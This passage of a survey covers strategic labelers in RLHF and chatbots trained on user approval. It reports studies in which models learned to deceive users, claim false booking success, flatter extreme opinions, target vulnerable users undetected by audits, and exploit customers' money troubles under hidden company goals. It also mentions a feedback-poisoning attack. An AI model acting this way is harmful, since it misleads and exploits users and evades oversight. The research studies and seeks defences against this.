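where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the labelers' data cover the best policy. The factor $k$ makes the second term expensive to control. With ten times as many labelers, each has to make about 100 times as many comparisons to keep it the same size.

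The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average. The preprint's proof assumes the two are close when there are many labelers. This is true if weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not in general. If 60% of a population have a weight of −0.1 and 40% have +1, the average is 0.34 but the median stays at −0.1 however many people take part. The method then does not converge to the best policy.

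The limit on gains from misreporting also requires that the model can adjust each feature independently. Only the sign of each median then matters, and a labeler who wants more of a feature cannot turn a negative median positive by exaggerating a weight that is already positive. The $1/k$ limit does not apply to the method under this assumption because the proof of that limit uses mutually exclusive answers.

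Real answers involve trade-offs, which can again give labelers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a model can offer more detail or more warmth, but not both. Three labelers have weights of −1, 0.4 and 1 on detail, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 on warmth. The medians are 0.4 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, so the model offers warmth. The second labeler prefers detail and can get it by reporting a weight of 1 on detail, which raises that median to 1.

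### Following a random labeler

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose methods that count only which answer each labeler prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating has no effect. One method is a lottery in which the model chooses each answer as often as a randomly picked labeler would. If 60% of labelers prefer answer A, the model gives A 60% of the time. They prove that this method is strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can gain by misreporting their preference. They also show that a single trained model can reproduce the lottery's average effect on every labeler to any desired accuracy.

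Ordinary RLHF comes close to this method only if labelers always choose the answer they prefer, each has the same influence on every question, and training uses the same mix of questions as deployment. The model must also choose between answers at the fitted rates, which rules out the reward maximization that turned a 58% preference into 96%.

The table shows the total true welfare under each method in the example with five labelers, when the model can set the feature to +1 or −1. The last column gives the average over the lottery.

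| Labelers' true weights | Sum of reports | Median | Random labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at −0.1, one at +0.2, all honest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| The same, but the fifth reports +1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Three at −0.1, two at +1, all honest | 1.70 | −1.70 | −0.34 |

In the last row, both strategyproof methods leave people worse off in total than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random labeler can lose almost all of the best possible welfare, typically when a minority has a strong preference that a large majority weakly opposes. They found no such extreme conflict in data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, so the method lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. The language model data covered 2,387 people, with preferences summarized by 15 features, and some of these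 people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for every labeler. But setting the highest minimum that everyone can reach amounts to using the max-min objective, which labelers can manipulate by appearing worse off than they are.

### Payments

Payment schemes can make honest feedback worthwhile and still account for how strongly people feel. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that, without payments, groups with a stake in a model can usually gain by misreporting their preferences. Many proposed payment schemes extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which participants pay for any loss their reports impose on others.

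In the example, the fifth labeler's exaggeration changes the feature from −1 to +1. The fifth labeler gains 0.4, but the other four lose 0.8 in total. Under the VCG rule, the fifth labeler would pay 0.8, so exaggerating is no longer worthwhile. When two labelers have a weight of +1 and three have −0.1, the model uses the feature and nobody pays, because no single labeler's report changes the result. The VCG rule therefore gives the best outcome in both cases, unlike the median.

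Payment schemes require labelers to put a price on the model's behavior and be willing to pay it. People with more money can also buy more influence, much as applicants with larger manipulation budgets can raise their scores further. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings.

### Rewarding accurate labelers

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward. In each round, labelers report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer deploys the model, observes which answers customers prefer, and multiplies each labeler's weight by

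$$1-\alpha\times(\text{mean squared error of the labeler's reports}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. A labeler who believes the probability is 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and of 0.30 from reporting 1, so honesty preserves more weight. Over $T$ rounds, the method's total error exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most a multiple of $\sqrt T$. With a simple average, the excess can grow in proportion to $T$. Hao and Duan's simulations used randomly generated preferences.

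Hao and Duan assume that labelers want as much weight as possible, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers care about how the AI behaves. Under Hao and Duan's assumption, taking the median of the reports does not give labelers a reason to be truthful. Each labeler tries to submit the median report, so they all converge on the same arbitrary number.

Weighting labelers by accuracy can also leave a minority with little influence. Suppose customers prefer one kind of answer 80% of the time. A labeler who reports 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.16, while one who honestly expects customers to share a minority taste and reports 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.65. With $\alpha=0.1$, the second labeler has about 8% of the first one's weight after 50 rounds.

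Whether this is a flaw depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labelers who apply the designer's standards, labelers who provide evidence about some fact, and labelers who have the authority to decide how the model behaves. It makes sense to give less weight to labelers who provide inaccurate evidence, but not to labelers who have the authority to decide and disagree with the majority.

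*Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates users' reliability without waiting for customers' reactions. Its method shows each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer that model's answers. This can filter out careless users, but a strategic user could still get a high weight by choosing honestly whenever one answer is clearly better and misreporting only on the questions they care about.

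### Tolerating a limited error

A developer can also accept that some feedback is wrong and limit the damage. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume that for every pair of answers, the true probability of preferring one to the other differs from the observed probability by at most $\rho$. They train the model to minimize its loss under the worst error within this limit.

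The worst case has a simple form. For two answers, let $h$ be the log of how much more likely the model has made the first relative to the second, compared with the reference model. When people prefer the first answer, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, and when they prefer the second it is $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$. These differ by exactly $\beta|h|$. The worst error shifts a probability of $\rho$ toward the answer with the higher loss, so

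$$\text{worst-case loss}=\text{ordinary loss}+\rho\beta\,\mathbb E|h|.$$

The penalty discourages the model from departing from the reference model on weak evidence. Suppose the five labelers in the earlier example compare two answers that differ by one unit of the feature. If all five are honest, they choose the answer with more of it 49.0% of the time overall. The fifth labeler's exaggeration raises this to 52.6%. With $\rho=0.04$, the worst-case loss is lowest if the model keeps the reference model's balance between the two answers, so the exaggeration has no effect. The model would also keep that balance if honest labelers chose the answer 52.6% of the time.

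If all labelers judge every pair, a dishonest share $s$ of them can shift the observed probability by at most $s$, so a developer can set $\rho$ to the largest dishonest share it expects. But the method cannot distinguish dishonest labelers from an honest minority of the same size, and it doesn't make honesty the best strategy. Li and colleagues prove only that training approaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement, and only for a simplified class of models with finitely many answers.

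### How often labelers are strategic

The theorems describe what labelers could gain by misreporting, but not how many try. Paid contractors who compare answers on routine tasks may not care how the model turns out or know how the developer combines their choices. Strategic behavior seems more likely when participants have a stake in the result, for example when a developer invites the public to decide how a model should discuss politics.

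Experiments show that people change their behavior when they know it will train an AI. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. According to WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, in one study of 213 participants, those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often. People gave up money to do this even when they would never encounter the AI.

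Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same pattern in five further experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People who had trained an AI kept up the behavior even after they knew their choices would no longer train anything, which suggests a habit more than a calculated strategy. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, so rejecting unfair offers may have been a gut reaction. The participants were also playing a game for money, not comparing a chatbot's answers.

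The evidence is more direct for feedback errors that need not be strategic. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, found substantial noise in a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, and removing the suspect labels improved the trained models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that labelers' inconsistency was systematic in two data sets. Removing the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

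Removing inconsistent labelers could make strategic behavior more effective. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeler with a weight of −0.1 on a feature chooses almost at random between answers that differ by one unit of that feature, and so often chooses differently when shown the same pair again. A consistency filter would remove this labeler but keep one who exaggerates by always picking the answer with more of the feature.

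## Models that adapt to their users' feedback

Strategic labelers know what they want and misreport it to change a model, but a model can also influence its users. When a company trains a chatbot on user approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, the chatbot can learn to change what users believe or want so that they approve more often. The company then trains the next version on those users' ratings.

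Suppose the company records each user $u$, their message $x$, the chatbot's reply $y$ and whether the user approved ($a=1$) or not ($a=0$). If the model in round $t$ has parameters $\theta_t$, the distribution map produces each record in three steps:

$$(u,x)\sim P_t,\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid u,x),\qquad a\sim A_t(\cdot\mid u,x,y).$$

$P_t$ describes who uses the chatbot and what they ask, and $A_t$ describes how likely they are to approve of a reply. Deploying a new model changes the replies even if users stay the same, which violates a static guarantee's assumption of one fixed distribution. $P_t$ and $A_t$ can change too, because they depend on what earlier models told people. Because $a$ measures only approval, a user who doesn't notice that a reply is false may still rate it highly.

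Repeated retraining is not guaranteed to settle either. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem generally doesn't apply to repeated RLHF, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the penalty for departing from it has weight $\beta = 0.01$. If the first answer's reward rises from 0.01 below the second's to 0.01 above it, the trained model goes from giving the first answer 27% of the time to 73%. With no penalty, the model switches completely from the second answer to the first.

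Even when retraining converges, the feedback loop makes the result harder to measure. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors carry over from earlier rounds, because an inaccurate model changes which data are collected. If 80% of each round's error carries over to the next, the long-run standard error is 1.67 times what one would estimate from the latest sample alone, and a nominal 95% confidence interval based on that estimate contains the stable value only 76% of the time. Gao and colleagues found such shortfalls in coverage in simulations, including one of a language model system that helps choose its own training data.

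### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this loop with other language models simulating the users and rating the replies. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. After each round they trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of comparisons. Harmful replies could earn approval in all four of their tasks.

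| Task | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Politics | A question reveals the user's opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

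These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In the therapy task, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while treating everyone else properly. This also happened when these users were not described as gullible.

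Misleading even a small group of vulnerable users can raise a model's approval, because the model can give different users different replies. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Honest replies win approval from 50% of them and 70% of other users, while misleading replies win approval from 90% of them and 20% of other users. A model that had to treat everyone alike would get more approval by being honest (69.6% overall) than by misleading everyone (21.4%). But a model that misleads only the vulnerable users gets 70.4%. Making the group smaller reduces the gain but doesn't remove it.

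Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy task, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

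The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed so that harmful replies could be rewarded. It shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are.

### What an average hides

A chatbot that misleads 2% of its users 90% of the time and never misleads the rest has an overall rate of 1.8%, the same as a chatbot that misleads everyone 1.8% of the time. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations with the first chatbot has a 16% chance of finding no misleading replies. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

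A guarantee for each group would show the difference. With a limit of 5% per group, the first chatbot fails and the second passes. But the auditor has to know who belongs to the vulnerable group, and would have to sample about 38,000 random users to find 769 of its members. Multicalibration and similar guarantees also cover only groups specified in advance, while a chatbot can respond to any cue in a conversation, including cues that nobody listed.

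The guarantee must also measure the right thing. In the example, the vulnerable users end up with 90% approval and everyone else with 70%. A max-min method based on approval would therefore prioritize raising everyone else's approval, because the vulnerable users it misleads appear more satisfied.

Later work has found similar targeting in newer models, without any training on user feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a \$150 voucher or a \$420 refund. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With hidden instructions from the company to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

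Jiang and colleagues compared messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's choice, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of replies. Across the nine open models, a hidden goal raised the rate of this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money problems than for those without. The difference was 6.7 points for anxious customers. Customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less exploitation than those who claimed to know more.

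An outside auditor can try to detect exploitation from the conversation alone. The best approach was right 79% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of exploitative and other replies. If it were 79% accurate on both kinds and only 1.8% of real replies were exploitative, about 94% of its alarms would be false.

Counting manipulative replies also doesn't show how much harm they do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models in conversations with people in the United States, Britain and India about public policy, finance and health. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study had 10,101 participants and found that how often a model gives manipulative replies does not reliably predict how well those replies manipulate people.

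### Competing for an audience

Companies that do not intend to mislead anyone may still reward whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. One training method reinforced the version most of these simulated people preferred. A second method did the same and also taught the model to predict the reasons they gave.

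El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version. The table shows the results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. They used GPT-4o to classify which messages were misleading.

| Setting | Model | Win rate against the original | Misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
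| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the election statements increased too, as did posts that encouraged harmful behavior.

The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than this. The 188.6% increase in disinformation reported for Qwen on social media is correct but starts from a rate of 1.7%. The paper also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The "increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3% in head-to-head comparisons,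 not a change in how much people bought.

The main weakness of El and Zou's experiment is its simulated audience. They repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biographies. The gains in win rate were similar or larger, and populism and deceptive marketing still increased. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

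One of the models, the trained Llama, was also tested on real people, who preferred its sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. However, participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. In a real market, a customer who received a phone case made of the wrong material could return it and avoid the seller, so misleading pitches may earn less.

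If every seller trained its model this way, two equally persuasive sellers would split the customers evenly again, so the gains would cancel out but the misleading claims would remain. El and Zou did not simulate this competition over many rounds, but it explains why a seller might feel forced to train its model the same way.

### When preferences change

In these experiments the simulated audiences had fixed tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes change as well. In each round, users choose their favorites from the model's output, and the next model learns from those choices. Users' preferences then move a little toward the new model's average output.

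Small advantages grow quickly in this loop. Suppose a model produces two kinds of content equally often, and users' slight preference for the first multiplies its odds by 2.7 in each round. After five rounds, the first kind makes up 99% of the output, even if users' preferences don't change. Wei and colleagues prove that, when the model learns only from users' choices, any kind of content with distinct features can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage, and users' preferences then match that content exactly. In a test with image models, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes. Cats took over when users initially preferred them instead.

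The final model is perfect if judged by user approval, but whether it is aligned with its users depends on which of their preferences count. This problem does not arise in lending, because repaying a loan means the same thing even if applicants change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, a user who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. He would rate the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100.

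- If the system maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them, it makes him a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three rounds ahead.
- If it uses only his final ratings, it does so even when it plans one round ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard RLHF, where people rate a reply after it has had its effect on them.
- If it uses his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind.

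Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find serious flaws in all of them. The most cautious one lets the system influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about would prefer the result to what would happen if the system did nothing. This prevents the system from manipulating Bob, but also from taking any other action in his case.

Two papers from 2026 argue that an assistant should take part in changes to people's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that an assistant loyal to a person's old values can hold that person back. In their model, a user's values move a fraction $w$ of the way toward values that suit current conditions in each step, and a fraction $\alpha$ toward the assistant's picture of the user. The assistant updates that picture by a fraction $\lambda$. If conditions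 change at a steady speed $v$, and other influences are left out, these rules imply that the user's values lag behind by

$$\frac{v}{w}\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big).$$

With $v=0.01$ and $w=0.1$, the lag is 0.1 without an assistant. An influential assistant that learns slowly ($\alpha=0.3$, $\lambda=0.05$) increases it to 0.7, while one that learns faster ($\lambda=0.3$) increases it only to 0.2. The user may not notice the larger lag, because in this model trust depends only on how well the assistant matches the user. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and recommend alignment that adapts over time.

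But an assistant that adapts quickly would also accept Bob's new interest in conspiracy theories as his own. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore want to govern how preferences change. They argue that an assistant cannot avoid influencing preferences, because people form them partly through the tools they use. People should endorse the resulting changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on good evidence and stay within limits on manipulation.

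This goal is hard to turn into a guarantee, because a person whom the system has manipulated may endorse the result. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable in a different story. If Bob's example were about a student who at first dislikes mathematics and later loves it, many people would want the system to intervene. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, because records of people's preferences cannot settle this on their own.

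### Protection that does not rely on approval

A company can protect its users without first resolving this dispute. It can prohibit some behavior whatever users think of it, or judge the model by something other than their approval.

A booking assistant, for instance, should never report success when the booking tool returned an error, and software can check this. El and Zou ran into another fixed limit when OpenAI's service refused to fine-tune a model on their election data, but they found no comparable limit for sales or social media. A model can learn to get around such rules, as the booking assistant did when it began discouraging users from booking. Counting how many users got the booking they asked for would catch both this behavior and false reports of success.

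A company can also use Jiang and colleagues' paired messages to test whether its assistant gives worse advice to customers who mention a difficulty, even if those customers are satisfied. However, it has to choose which difficulties to test, and the detectors were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

The company could also collect ratings from people the model has no information about. Williams and colleagues point out that the model then can't target individual raters' weaknesses. It could still learn tricks that work on most people.

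Some limits hold however users respond. In Wei and colleagues' model, the company can reserve a share $1-\eta$ of the training data for a fixed reference set and take only the rest from users' choices. If $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the share of content $x$ in the reference set, the next model produces it with probability

$$p_{t+1}(x)\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

If half the training data is reserved and 10% of the reserved half covers a minority topic, that topic makes up at least 5% of the output. Wei and colleagues state a result of this kind for the point where the loop settles, but the minimum holds in every round, however users behave, as long as the model reproduces the mix in its training data. In a test with a third of the data reserved, four kinds of image were each meant to keep a share of at least 8%, and after 20 rounds their shares were between 8.4% and 11.3%. The minimum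 protects the variety of content but does not ensure its accuracy.

They also prove that, with enough reference data, the model and its users' preferences always reach the same final state, whatever the starting point. This theorem applies much more narrowly than the inequality, because it assumes that all users share one set of preferences, which change by a known rule. It also requires an extremely high share of reference data when users choose decisively. If users pick an item 73% of the time over one whose reward is one point lower, at least 99.7% of the training data must come from the reference set. In the experiments, users chose so decisively that the theorem would allow their choices to make up only about one training example in ten billion. The experiments settled with users' choices making up 10% of the data, so the theorem's condition is far stricter than it needs to be, and the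 theorem does not explain why they settled.

### A certificate for model updates

A more direct approach is to certify every future version of a model before training it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define a safe update method as one that keeps the average of some measure of harm, $\phi$, below a limit $\delta$ whatever new data $\mathcal D'$ arrive:

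$$\text{for every } \mathcal D':\quad \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta.$$

Here $\theta'$ is the updated model, and $P$ is the distribution of cases on which the company wants to preserve good behavior. In the experiments, $\phi$ is the error rate.

The method looks for a safe range for each of the model's parameters. For each test case, it bounds the worst result that any parameters within those ranges could give, then averages these bounds. If the average is low enough, every model within the ranges is safe. The company can then train on any data with any method, as long as it moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest allowed value.

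Hoeffding's inequality extends the result from the test cases to $P$, provided the company did not use those cases to choose the ranges. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the average bound must be below 1.1% with 1,000 test cases, or 3.8% with 10,000.

The theorem covers any change in the training data, so the certificate would still hold if users misreported their preferences, left or changed their minds. It would also hold under the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), where a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to others. But the certificate covers only the behavior that $\phi$ measures on $P$, so the attack could still make the model spread a new falsehood about a subject missing from the test cases.

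The theorem does not cover changes in the inputs the model receives. If users respond to the chatbot by asking different questions, $P$ no longer describes what they ask. A company that can bound this change can adjust the certificate. For example, if new kinds of conversation replace at most 10% of the old ones, a certified error rate of 5% can rise to at most 15%.

The certificate also applies to an average, so a 2% limit would allow an update that misleads the vulnerable 2% of users 90% of the time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine certificates for several tasks by keeping only the parameter values that are safe for all of them, and a company could do the same for groups of users. It would need to know the groups and have enough test cases from each, and the parameter ranges left for learning would be narrower.

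Those ranges are already a problem for large models, because the calculated bounds become looser as a network gets deeper and wider. This can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful certificates for classifiers of images, hate speech and product reviews, though in one image test they updated only the network's last layer. A chatbot has far more parameters than these classifiers, and deciding whether a reply misled someone is harder than checking a label.
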